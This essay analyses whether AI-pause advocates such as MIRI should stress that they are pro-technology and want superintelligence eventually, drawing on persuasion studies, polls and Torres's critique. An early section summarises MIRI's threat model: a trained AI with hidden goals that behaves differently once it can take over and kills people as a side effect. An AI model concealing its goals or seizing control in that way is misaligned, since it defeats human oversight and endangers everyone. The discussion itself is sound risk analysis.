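# Should AI pause advocates stress that they are pro-technology and want superintelligence eventually?

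## What MIRI says about building superintelligence later

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide. Superintelligence (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built it, though the leading AI companies are trying to. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000, and Nate Soares is its president. In September 2025 the two published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, with a long online supplement of questions and answers.

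Yudkowsky and Soares also say that they like technology and that humanity should build superintelligence one day. Other advocates of a halt have to decide whether to say the same, how prominently, and to whom.

### The halt and the reasons for it

MIRI demands an enforced international halt to the development of more powerful AI, with no fixed end date. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described one version in a podcast interview, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (Greenberg, 2026). The United States and China would sign first and then bring in their allies. They would move AI chips into data centres that both countries monitor, and owners would have to register any linked cluster as powerful as 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, a limit that companies already exceed. Inspectors would monitor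 training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. People could keep using today's AI systems.

In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, MIRI concedes that because nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie, preventing superintelligence for decades "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". Its proposed measures, which it offers as first drafts, include making it illegal to publish some AI research. MIRI's leaders say they like technology and call superintelligence an exception, but that exception also covers much other AI research.

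MIRI's 2025 briefing *The Problem* explains why MIRI makes so large a demand. It argues that AI progress will not stall at the human level, because computers already run far faster than brains and developers can enlarge them at will. It also argues that very capable systems will pursue goals tenaciously, because long and difficult tasks require tenacity. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has no feelings about its opponent but still works around obstacles to winning.

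Developers do not write goals into a modern AI. They run a training procedure that adjusts a large network until its outputs score well. MIRI holds that this shapes the system's behaviour without determining its ultimate goals. It also argues that nobody can test those goals properly, because a system may act quite differently once it has a chance to take over. In MIRI's view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would use the planet's resources for its own ends, and people would die as a side effect.

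MIRI's research leadership puts the likelihood of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments step in soon. Bourgon told Greenberg that he would say 75 percent or more on some days and 25 percent on others, and that either risk is unacceptable. Many informed people reject the argument. One reader who replied to MIRI's 2024 communications strategy put the risk below 20 percent and complained that MIRI offers no testable predictions about the years before the catastrophe.

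Most of this argument is about what a superintelligence could do, but the step about goals concerns how people currently build AI. MIRI thinks that better ways exist in principle, though it calls them a long-term hope. If no better way were possible, nobody could believe the book's title and still want superintelligence someday.

### Two claims that need separating

The *pro-technology claim* is that the speaker favours technology in general and objects to superintelligence as an exception. The *eventual-superintelligence claim* is that humanity should build superintelligence one day, once it is safe to do so.

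Being pro-technology does not imply wanting superintelligence eventually. A doctor might be delighted by vaccines, self-driving cars and software that predicts the shapes of proteins, yet hope that nobody ever builds a machine that can outthink the whole of humanity. She could honestly say that she is pro-technology, but not that she wants superintelligence eventually. An audience also learns different things from the two claims. From the first it learns what sort of person is speaking, and from the second, where she wants the world to end up.

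In much of its writing, MIRI neither says that it wants superintelligence eventually nor denies it. On its About page, MIRI asks for a stop to AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's goals match what its makers, or people generally, want. That position allows superintelligence later, but people can support it without wanting superintelligence, as our doctor could.

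### Where the statements appear

In January 2024 Bourgon published a strategy update explaining that MIRI would now put policy and public communication ahead of research. In the update's main text, MIRI (2024) says that a safe passage to smarter-than-human AI would bring "unprecedented levels of prosperity". In a footnote to the policy goal, it goes further and says it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. The footnote cites Soares's essay "Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient".

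Four months later MIRI's communications manager set out how the institute would talk to policymakers, their advisers and the public. A heading gives the objective as "Shut it Down". In a footnote to that heading, MIRI (2024) writes that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic" and that humanity should build them "only once we know how to do so safely". The main text never mentions this again, which is a little odd in a post where MIRI promises its full, unvarnished message and criticises other organisations for watering theirs down. But the footnote is attached to the institute's most important sentence and predates the book by sixteen months, so nobody can fairly call the claim an afterthought to the book's publicity.

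The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is limited to current methods and understanding, though the title is not. The thesis sentence, which Lawfare quotes in full and *Book Review* places on page 7, is that everyone will die if any group builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a scathing review, notes that the whole paragraph is in bold. Soares repeated these limits on the Clearer Thinking podcast in October 2025. When the host asked whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he began his answer with modern methods and the current lack of understanding.

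The limits make the thesis compatible with building superintelligence later, but they are not a recommendation to build it. In the bold paragraph, the authors condemn a way of building superintelligence but don't say whether they hope for a better one.

The hope of eventually building superintelligence appears in the supplement, particularly in MIRI's *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* There, Yudkowsky and Soares call themselves "ardent fans of most technology" and describe superintelligent AI as "a uniquely dangerous technology". They also write, "We do think humanity should build artificial superintelligence someday." They add that they care about minds of every kind, including ones that run on transistors, and that a future locked into the values of 21st-century humans would be dystopian.

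Yudkowsky and Soares write that most people simply do not want a rogue AI to kill them or their families. They say the page is for a smaller group, including some prominent AI researchers and executives, who suspect that anyone opposed to superintelligence must be technophobic or bigoted in favor of humans. They call these readers "our fellow technophiles". They also say that the whole question of non-human values, which includes building superintelligence someday, "isn't a topic that seems important for the core argument" of the book.

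MIRI gives the point more weight elsewhere in the supplement. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* answers no, and explains that MIRI wants a ban because superintelligence is so dangerous, "not because we hate AI, or technology, or scientific progress". It calls this "worth stressing" because many people present a false choice between racing ahead and letting civilisation fade out on one planet. So MIRI thinks the point can matter a great deal when the audience believes that a halt means giving up on the future.

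Few readers will come across either page by chance. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they did not design the supplement to be read end to end, and that the book covers "the entire core argument" by itself. So someone who buys the book and never visits the website gets the warning without the fullest statement of the hope. Some critics go further and accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their aims from the book's readers.

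Bourgon's 2026 interview with Greenberg is the most prominent of these statements. Before Bourgon had made any case for the danger, Greenberg asked why anyone would try to build a superintelligence. Bourgon replied that it would be great to have one someday if people could steer it to good ends. Greenberg later raised the strongest humanitarian objection to a pause, that people might go without cures and tutors. Bourgon complained that people use "doomer" for everyone from those who want no AI in anything to people like him, who think a steerable superintelligence would be "the single greatest thing that humanity could do for our future flourishing". He added, "I want that future." In the same answer, he said that today's chatbots, self-driving cars and the protein-structure program AlphaFold do not threaten humanity's existence.

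### What "once it is safe" requires

MIRI has described its condition for building superintelligence in different terms. The January 2024 update requires that humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, have "drastically changed", and that people be able to keep the systems out of the hands of malicious or careless actors. *The Problem* sets the minimum as a scientific consensus that humanity can build superintelligence without destroying itself. Bourgon asks for a "radically better understanding" of how anyone would do this even in principle.

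All of these set a very high standard. MIRI could "easily see" the work taking several generations of researchers. Elsewhere it mentions decades, and *Resources for Chapter 13* says only "a long period of time". A listener who takes "someday" to mean 2035 has misunderstood MIRI's position.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to make people smarter before anyone builds superintelligence. MIRI's *Why would making humans smarter help?* says that alignment does not look fundamentally unsolvable, only far beyond present researchers, who cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely feels right. It compares them to alchemists who were sure they were making progress on turning lead into gold. Scientists can usually recover from such mistakes, because they see that an idea has failed and try again. With superintelligence, on MIRI's account, the first serious mistake would kill the researchers,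 so they could not try again.

So MIRI proposes using biotechnology to make some researchers one or two steps smarter than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. People that intelligent might notice their own rationalisations, and their plans might work when they expect them to. They would also start with ordinary human motives, which no one knows how to give an AI. Many of them would then need to work on AI alignment for years or decades. Some methods on the reading list in MIRI's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* alter embryos, so researchers made that way would have to grow up first.

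Enhancing human intelligence could also speed up the development of dangerous AI. According to a reply to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, an essay on MIRI's past strategy, existing geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI, so a world with more of them might reach the same disaster sooner. MIRI's plan partly addresses this worry because enhancement would come after the halt, and MIRI insists that it cannot run alongside an AI race. But raw intelligence and good judgement about AI risk do not seem to go together, according to the same reply, and a halt would not change that. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that it is reasonable to fear a power grab by the enhanced team, and they want its members to be visibly altruistic and to work in a carefully designed institution.

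MIRI writes that it is "very uncertain" whether its human enhancement plan would work, and that the plan is one example among several possible paths. People who dislike human enhancement can still support MIRI's call to halt AI development, and even share its hope for superintelligence, and argue about the rest afterwards.

MIRI has not specified who would decide that the condition has been met, or on what evidence. In the 2024 footnote where it calls permanent abstention a tragedy, it also warns that regulators may struggle to recognise when it is safe to proceed. To get around this, Soares suggested pursuing enhanced humans, or human brains copied into computers, where success would be easier to recognise. MIRI's list of questions also covers whose goals a superintelligence should serve. MIRI calls this question "thorny" and says that the halt is necessary whatever the answer. Bourgon likewise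 told Greenberg that solving the safety problem would leave open who gets to steer.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say "someday" because they doubt that any ban can last forever. Researchers would gradually find cheaper methods, or a rogue group would evade the inspectors, and preventing this permanently might take "draconian control" over what people think and do. They would consider a permanent ban a poor choice even if it didn't require such control. Someone who shared only their doubt that a ban can last would have reason to prepare for superintelligence without looking forward to it.

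### From building superintelligence to asking for a halt

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky soon concluded this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment. It spent most of the next two decades working on that problem and building a community around it. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". After ChatGPT appeared, the public and politicians were more willing to listen than MIRI had expected, and in 2023 MIRI made an international halt its main policy goal.

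This history is useful to anyone defending the eventual-superintelligence claim. People who set out to build superintelligence, and gave up because they could not see how to do it safely, have no need to feign enthusiasm for it. Critics read the same record as a series of reversals. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, describes Yudkowsky as moving from ecstasy to caution and finally to "rejecting the possibility that AI could ever be aligned". The title of Yudkowsky's book makes that last claim an easy mistake, but it is wrong, since the supplement says that alignment looks solvable in principle.

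*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* makes the more serious complaint that MIRI still planned, around 2013, to build a world-altering "Friendly AI" itself, and that this predictably drew others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, into the race and left little attention or money for anyone who wanted to stop. Defenders reply in the comments that MIRI mostly did alignment research and tried to build a public field, and that talking about superintelligence was a separate decision from trying to build it. One defender thinks the plan to build Friendly AI did little to speed up the race, but concedes that talking about superintelligence probably did.

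## What the statement may gain in credibility, and with whom

Critics can dismiss a call for a halt by calling its advocates Luddites, because if advocates simply dislike technology, nobody has to examine their reasons. Saying they are pro-technology prevents this dismissal, at least among listeners who believe them. Saying they want superintelligence eventually may do more, because it presents them as wanting the technology they are asking the world not to build yet.

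### The Luddite charge

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) described an "upward spiral" of markets and technology that has run for centuries "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". He was referring to opponents of progress in general and did not name advocates of an AI pause, but elsewhere in the manifesto he criticizes people who warn about AI. 404 Media, in *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, quotes a passage on a "mass demoralization campaign" that Andreessen thinks has run for six decades against technology and life. The first name he lists for this campaign is "existential risk", the usual term for threats to humanity's survival. On that account, someone who warns that AI could kill everyone is working against technology even if she loves it.

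Andreessen also argues that any slowdown will cause deaths, because he believes AI can prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He calls such deaths "a form of murder". Declaring a love of technology doesn't answer this argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. If advocates of a halt add that they want superintelligence eventually, they might even help him. If a steerable superintelligence would be as good for humanity as Bourgon says, then every year without one is a greater loss. Advocates have to reply that building it now would cause deaths rather than prevent them, which returns the debate to how dangerous it is.

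Some recent opponents of a ban or a slowdown have objected on other grounds. Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), a column on a conservative site, recommends focusing on regulation and security instead. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Neither objection gets weaker when MIRI says that it likes technology. Ortutay and Sanders also report that leaders of the companies developing the most advanced AI, who would be hard to call Luddites, are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

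### Why a reluctant witness can persuade

A speaker's credibility matters a good deal in this debate, because nobody can show listeners the danger directly. One reason, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) explains in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, is that if a human can describe in detail how a superintelligence might destroy humanity, then finding that route did not take superhuman intelligence. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein could warn President Roosevelt about particular fissionable materials, but nobody can be so specific about the plans of a mind that doesn't exist yet.

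In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a criminal who argued against his own side, for stronger law enforcement, was very persuasive. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* explains that people tend to trust a speaker who has nothing to gain. A criminal has something to lose from stronger law enforcement, so it is hard to see why he would argue for it unless he believed in it.

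Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken ran a subtler test, published in 1978. Wood's master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), describes the method. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main company was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers wrote the case so that participants began without a preference. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech for the environmental side. Some participants learned that he had ties to industry, and others that he had ties to environmental groups. The researchers also varied whether he spoke to company workers or to a mix of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

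The lawyer was more persuasive when his background suggested he would take the opposite position. Participants who knew of his environmental ties thought he was sincere but that the ties had distorted his view of the facts. They judged him more harshly when he told an audience what it wanted to hear, because they doubted that he meant it.

People who call Yudkowsky a Luddite may believe he is sincere but think that he dislikes machines and that this has warped his judgement, much as participants thought of the environmentalist lawyer. Evidence that he likes machines might therefore help him, though insisting that he is sincere would not.

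The findings about audiences are more awkward for MIRI. Lumen Learning, a publisher of online textbooks, contrasts a paid expert witness, whose testimony people may discount, with someone who argues for an opinion in front of a person who disagrees. Technology enthusiasts don't want to hear Bourgon ask for a halt, which counts in favour of his honesty, but they do like to hear that he wants superintelligence too, so a wary listener could take that for flattery. He would seem more candid if he told people who fear AI that he wants superintelligence.

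An example with invented numbers shows why a sensible listener might respond this way. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real. She thinks a lifelong opponent of technology would be 90 percent likely to call for a halt if the danger were real and 80 percent likely if it were not. By Bayes' rule, his call should raise her estimate only to 22 percent. She thinks a technology enthusiast would be 50 percent likely to make the same call if the danger were real and 10 percent likely if it were not, so the enthusiast's call should raise her estimate from 20 to 56 percent.

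### A weaker result when the alternative is silence

Most of the evidence above compares speakers who argue against their leanings with speakers who argue in line with them. But MIRI is choosing between stating its leanings and leaving them out, so the more useful comparison is with speakers whose leanings the audience doesn't know.

Wood included such a speaker in the experiment for her thesis. She recruited 487 women studying psychology, and 288 of them read a persuasive message from a fictional student called Jim H. Jim argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, always taking the side opposite to the reader's. (Wood left out most of the other women because they had no clear view on the topic.) Before reading the message, some had seen an interview in which Jim defended unlimited free speech, and others one in which he opposed it. A control group learned nothing about his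 views on free speech.

Readers thought Jim less biased when he argued against his known leanings than when he argued in line with them. Yet neither version of Jim changed opinions detectably more or less than a Jim whose leanings readers didn't know. Wood writes in her results that the Jim who argued as expected persuaded more than the one who didn't, but in her discussion she writes the reverse. With roughly a hundred readers in each group, she could easily have missed a modest effect, but her study is still weak support for the idea that announcing a contrary leaning works better than saying nothing. She also mentions a 1968 experiment in which a speaker who argued as expected lost a little credibility but persuaded just as well as a speaker about whom the audience had no expectations.

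These results apply best to listeners who come with no suspicions, and the pro-technology claim may have very little effect on someone who had never wondered about the speaker's attitude to technology. But some listeners already assume that anyone who wants to stop AI must hate technology, and silence leaves that assumption in place. For them, the claim makes the speaker a reluctant witness instead of an apparent technophobe, which is much closer to the comparison in the river experiment.

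Two other findings from the thesis are relevant to a demand as large as MIRI's. An extreme message changed opinions about as much as a moderate one, although Wood had expected readers to reject an extreme position whoever took it. This is only mildly encouraging, because Jim's extreme position was that the university "definitely" should or shouldn't allow pornography, which is less extreme than closing down a field of research. Readers also remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he defied their expectations than when they knew nothing about him. If that holds more widely, an audience impressed by a converted technologist may remember less of the case for a halt.

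### Where MIRI differs from the lawyer

The researchers told participants about the lawyer's background. But advocates of a halt usually have to describe their own background, and they have an obvious reason to exaggerate how much they like technology.

Yudkowsky's early writing is better evidence that he is pro-technology than his word. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), a review in an online magazine, cites his essay "Staring into the Singularity", in which he called reaching the Singularity (roughly, the point at which superintelligence transforms history) as fast as possible "the Interim Meaning of Life". Damien Broderick quoted the essay in *The Spike*, a book on accelerating technology published in 2001, more than twenty years before MIRI made a halt its main policy goal. Advocates with a record like that would do better to point to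 it than to say they love technology.

But the record is old, and many listeners now know Yudkowsky only as the man who says that superintelligence will kill everyone, so they expect him to call for a halt. The criminal in the 1966 experiment was still a criminal when he argued for stronger law enforcement, whereas Yudkowsky gave up his early position long ago and has built a career on the new one.

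Nielsen is a better example of the reluctant witness. Much of his work from 2011 to 2015 was on AI, and he wrote a book about neural networks. He calls science and technology a core part of his identity, and describes his conflict over AI as "unpleasant, sometimes gut-wrenching". He considered changing careers and taking his book offline. A listener can see that the worry has been hard on him, so he doesn't need to promise superintelligence later to make it believable.

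A listener who hears that a speaker wants superintelligence eventually may suspect that he wants a halt so that his own friends can build it later. In the invented example, suppose this suspicion leads her to think there is a 40 percent chance that an enthusiast would call for a halt even if there were no danger. His call should then move her from 20 percent to only 24, hardly more than the technophobe's did. The pro-technology claim invites less suspicion, since liking vaccines and self-driving cars gives nobody much of a reason to want AI research stopped.

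### An enthusiast who knows the history and still says no

The Mindplex reviewer is about as good a test of the statement as a single reader can be, and still rejected the halt. The reviewer has followed Yudkowsky since the 1990s, when both read the Extropians mailing list, a forum for optimistic futurists. The reviewer also found a footnote in which *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that life from Earth, including superhuman AI minds, "should eventually go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder", though people shouldn't "commit suicide by trying to do it next year".

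The reviewer's reasons have little to do with whether Yudkowsky likes technology. The reviewer agrees that nobody can solve the alignment problem, but expects a superintelligence to have a wide range of values, with room for compassion. On this view, something smarter will replace humanity in any case, and we should think of it as our grandchildren. The reviewer also thinks governments could not enforce the halt, because one very clever person might make a breakthrough with a single graphics chip or none, and does not trust "the authorities" to decide what to ban.

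Yudkowsky's history did not give him the credibility with the reviewer that a defender of the statement would hope for. The reviewer allows that he may have thought hard and changed his mind, but calls it a U-turn and prefers "the original Yudkowsky". People who stayed in a movement can see someone who left as a deserter, even when outsiders see him as a reluctant witness.

One reader's reaction doesn't show that the statement fails with enthusiasts in general, and this reader holds an unusual view about humanity's successors. But Nielsen offers a reason to expect similar resistance from others. He suspects that people's sense of the danger comes from thousands of hours of training in a particular field. He thinks physicists and chemists have a feeling for how much destructive potential is hidden in the physical world, and that many economists don't. If he is right, a technologist who learns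 that Yudkowsky is a fellow enthusiast may listen more politely but still find the danger implausible.

### Who is listening

Enthusiasts who want faster progress are a small part of the American public. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, 64 percent of US adults said that AI is developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders report that 27 percent thought the pace about right and only 8 percent thought it too slow. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) has similar figures from February, with 63 percent saying too quickly, 19 percent about right, 2 percent too slowly and 16 percent not sure.

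People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily dislike technology. About half of the adults in the October poll also said it was extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation, and at least about one adult in seven must be both in that group and among the 64 percent. The pro-technology claim describes these people fairly well, and they might be glad to hear that they can support a halt without giving up on innovation. These figures are no evidence that they want superintelligence, now or later.

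Whether the statement wins support overall depends on how many enthusiasts are in the audience. In a hypothetical audience of 1,000 people, 200 are enthusiasts. If making both claims raises support for a halt among the enthusiasts by 10 percentage points, the speaker gains 20 supporters. A fall of 2.5 points among the other 800 would cancel that gain. If the audience were split evenly, the same rise among enthusiasts would add 50 supporters, and support among the rest would have to fall by 10 points to cancel it.

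| Enthusiasts among 1,000 listeners | Supporters gained if their support rises 10 points | Fall among the other listeners that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 0.9 points |
| 200 | 20 | 2.5 points |
| 500 | 50 | 10 points |
| 800 | 80 | 40 points |

The top row matches the share of US adults who think AI is moving too slowly, which is only a rough proxy for the share of enthusiasts. With an audience like that, the statement probably loses more people than it wins over if it puts off even one in a hundred of the others. At a conference of AI engineers, which might look more like the bottom row, the statement would have to put off a large share of the other listeners to cancel the gain.

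The table weights every listener equally, but a campaign might not want to. An engineer at a leading AI company or a technology adviser to a senator may have more influence over a halt than an ordinary voter. If each of the 200 enthusiasts counted as much as four other people, support among the other 800 would have to fall by 10 points, rather than 2.5, to cancel the gain. Support among the 800 might also not fall at all, and some of them, such as people who want both innovation and a slower pace, could become more supportive.

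A survey experiment could replace the invented numbers with real ones. Researchers would ask people how they feel about technology, then show each person one of four randomly assigned versions of the same call for a halt: with neither claim, with either one alone, or with both. Testing the claims separately matters because the pro-technology claim might bring most of the gain and the eventual-superintelligence claim most of the loss. The sample would have to be large. If about half of people initially support a halt, researchers need roughly 400 enthusiasts per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point rise at the usual 5 percent significance level. To detect a 2.5-point fall among everyone else, they need about 6,300 non-enthusiasts per version. A campaign that tested its message on a few hundred people could detect the rise in support among enthusiasts but miss an offsetting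 fall among everyone else.

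## What the statement may cost in trust

Some people already want superintelligence stopped but trust MIRI less because it hopes somebody will build superintelligence later. They want to know what the halt is for, and better arguments about the danger won't reassure them because they accept that the danger is real.

### Torres's charge

The philosopher Émile P. Torres makes the fullest case for distrust in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an October 2025 Truthdig essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Torres expects that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and wants a permanent ban. But Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding what they want after the halt.

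Torres argues that most readers will take the book's title literally, as a warning never to build superintelligence, when the authors mean that nobody should build it soon. The authors admit elsewhere, in the footnote to MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, that they want it eventually. In the future they hope for, technologically transformed "posthumans" would replace our species, so on Torres's account our species dies out whether or not superintelligence escapes control.

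Torres is right that the book's title contains no "yet". Torres also quotes a line from the book, "Humanity could still decide not to build it", which a reader could easily take to mean never building it. But Torres leaves out the sentence, printed in bold, that limits the book's thesis to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. Soares also stated this limit on Clearer Thinking.

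Torres is wrong to claim that Yudkowsky and Soares want to build superintelligence "as quickly as possible". Yudkowsky acknowledges in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that he once wanted that, but he and Soares now want a halt that could last for generations. Torres may mean "as soon as it is safe", but few readers would take "as quickly as possible" that way.

The accusation of concealment is about half right. Torres says that Yudkowsky and Soares don't convey their hopes in the book, yet mocks them for wanting to "fill the stars with fun and wonder", a phrase from the book's footnote about superhuman AI minds that the Mindplex reviewer found. They are plainer on the book's website, where they say, on the same page about the benefits of AI, that they both "dream of wonderful transhumanist futures". (Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go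 beyond human limits, including ageing and death.) That makes it hard to maintain that they hide a transhumanist agenda, but someone who read only the book's main text could finish it without learning of their transhumanism.

### Yudkowsky on humanity's successors

The last and most serious step of Torres's argument depends on what counts as extinction. Torres distinguishes *terminal extinction*, in which our species dies out, from *final extinction*, in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. If everyone alive in 2200 had copied their mind into a computer and nobody had biological children any more, our species would soon be terminally extinct but not finally extinct. Torres believes that Yudkowsky and Soares object only to final extinction, but that readers take their warnings of "human extinction" to mean terminal extinction.

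Torres supports this with remarks from three conversations. In the first, MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), which had a chapter on one species succeeding another, Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not concerned about "being replaced by a better organism". His concern was that the organism wouldn't be better. This short remark can be read in two ways. Yudkowsky may have meant that he would welcome a better successor, or only that people misunderstand him if they think he fears AI because it isn't human. On either reading, he did not make the survival of *Homo sapiens* his main concern.

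The second remark comes from Daniel Faggella's interview with Yudkowsky on The Trajectory, a podcast that asks guests to define a "worthy successor" to humanity. The episode, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, came out in January 2025. Yudkowsky imagined a case in which sacrificing all of humanity was the only way, and a reliable way, to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. In that case, he said, "I would ultimately make that trade-off." He added that this isn't "the trade-off we are faced with".

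Torres reports this caveat, then writes that Yudkowsky would "happily" make the trade, though Yudkowsky's word was "ultimately". A few paragraphs later, Torres drops the conditions and says that Yudkowsky would sacrifice all of humanity to bring about his utopia. That is unfair, because Yudkowsky believes that building superintelligence now would kill everyone and produce nothing of value, so his stated priorities give him no reason to build it.

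The answer still tells people something about him. If a surgeon told a patient that he would let her die if that were the only sure way to save five others, she might look for another surgeon, even if such cases rarely come up. Ozy Brennan partly defends people who discuss cases like this. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan points out that moral philosophers use repugnant thought experiments to find where people's principles and intuitions conflict, and mostly ignore the results outside the classroom. But Brennan concedes that rationalists, the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning, are unusual in acting on some of their conclusions.

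In the third conversation, Yudkowsky described a happy future of "beings of light having lots of fun" and wondered whether people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave the planet as a park. Torres takes this as a callous proposal to eliminate us. The longer passage Torres quotes supports another reading. In it, Yudkowsky also sees a case for letting living people choose eternal youth without changes to their brains, so he could mean that people would move somewhere else rather than die.

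Yet in the same passage Yudkowsky asks whether it would be ethical to have human children once people could have transhuman ones, and compares it to deliberately having "a very crippled child". He doesn't propose to kill anyone, but if everyone came to agree with him, our species could disappear because nobody had human children. So Torres has reason to think the future Yudkowsky describes has little place for our species. The comparison itself could also make disabled people, and many others, distrust a campaign, whatever they think about AI.

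### What the supplement answers

The online supplement is much firmer about killing. In it, MIRI calls wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right" and describes killing everyone who gets in the way of one's vision of the future as "supervillain behavior". Yudkowsky and Soares say they care both about whether people alive now are killed and about the long-term future. They see no real conflict between the two, because they think backing off from superintelligence is the best choice for both.

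This is consistent with what Yudkowsky told Faggella only because one statement is about the choice people actually face and the other is about an imaginary one. Someone who supports MIRI because it puts living people first would learn from the interview that Yudkowsky wouldn't do so in every conceivable case.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the page mainly to answer the opposite criticism, that MIRI cares too much about humans. They quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all. They also say that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence built in a rush would probably leave the universe lifeless, and that people should aim for a future where "humans (or our descendants)" live alongside new kinds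 of minds.

Torres, who thinks that MIRI cares too little about humans, would object to the words in those brackets, because if "our descendants" includes posthumans, the sentence allows our species to disappear. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many people in the wider movement reject handing the world to AI but still want posthumans to replace our species, provided that the posthumans are "extensions of us". To reassure Torres's readers, an advocate would have to say that people who choose to stay human, and have human children, should always have a place. The supplement is compatible with that commitment but doesn't include it.

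Talk of eventual superintelligence may also remind listeners of eugenics. The Truthdig essay *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) opens with the investor Peter Thiel hesitating when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel eventually said yes, then explained that he wanted people to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres compares this with the goals of twentieth-century eugenicists and describes MIRI as "Thiel-funded". MIRI's own route to safe superintelligence involves making some people smarter, possibly by altering embryos, so an advocate who says "someday" and then explains how may confirm the association.

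Many religious people would have their own reasons to object. Someone who believes that God made human beings in his image might fully support a halt and still be appalled to hear an advocate hope for "godlike things". Torres calls the movement's ideas "a new, secular religion" in which people build their own heaven. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that this is natural and not especially sinister. That is a reasonable reply to a secular reader, but a believer might take it as confirmation that MIRI has a rival faith. Secular humanists who agree with Torres that our species is "an end in itself" and not a step towards something better won't be satisfied either.

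Bourgon described the benefits of superintelligence in much more familiar terms. He told Clearer Thinking that most of the greatest improvements in human welfare came from people using their intelligence to develop technology, and that a steerable superintelligence could bring more such improvements. Few listeners would be put off by "abundance and flourishing". But a listener who later comes across Yudkowsky's beings of light may feel that Bourgon told her only the part that was easy to accept.

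### The TESCREAL label

Torres places Yudkowsky and Soares in a movement called TESCREAL, an acronym Torres coined with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create posthuman minds, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Effective altruists use evidence and reason to try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great moral weight to effects on the distant future.

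Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, according to *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026). Someone who gives up a worldview after ten years can be persuasive, for the same reason Yudkowsky can be when he argues against building AI.

The TESCREAL label covers people who disagree sharply about AI, including Yudkowsky, who wants AI research paused indefinitely, and Andreessen, who thinks delaying AI will lead to deaths. Brennan finds the label most useful in a case like this, because it shows outsiders what the two men both take for granted, such as the belief that minds descended from ours can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to a medieval peasant noticing that Republicans and Democrats both believe in choosing leaders by voting. The peasant couldn't use that observation to predict how either party would vote on a bill, and people likewise can't use the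 TESCREAL label to predict who supports a halt.

Brennan complains that Torres treats the seven beliefs as a single ideology, as if anyone who holds one holds them all. Brennan says it isn't unusual for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, written by a self-described transhumanist, objects, "I'm a T but not an L".

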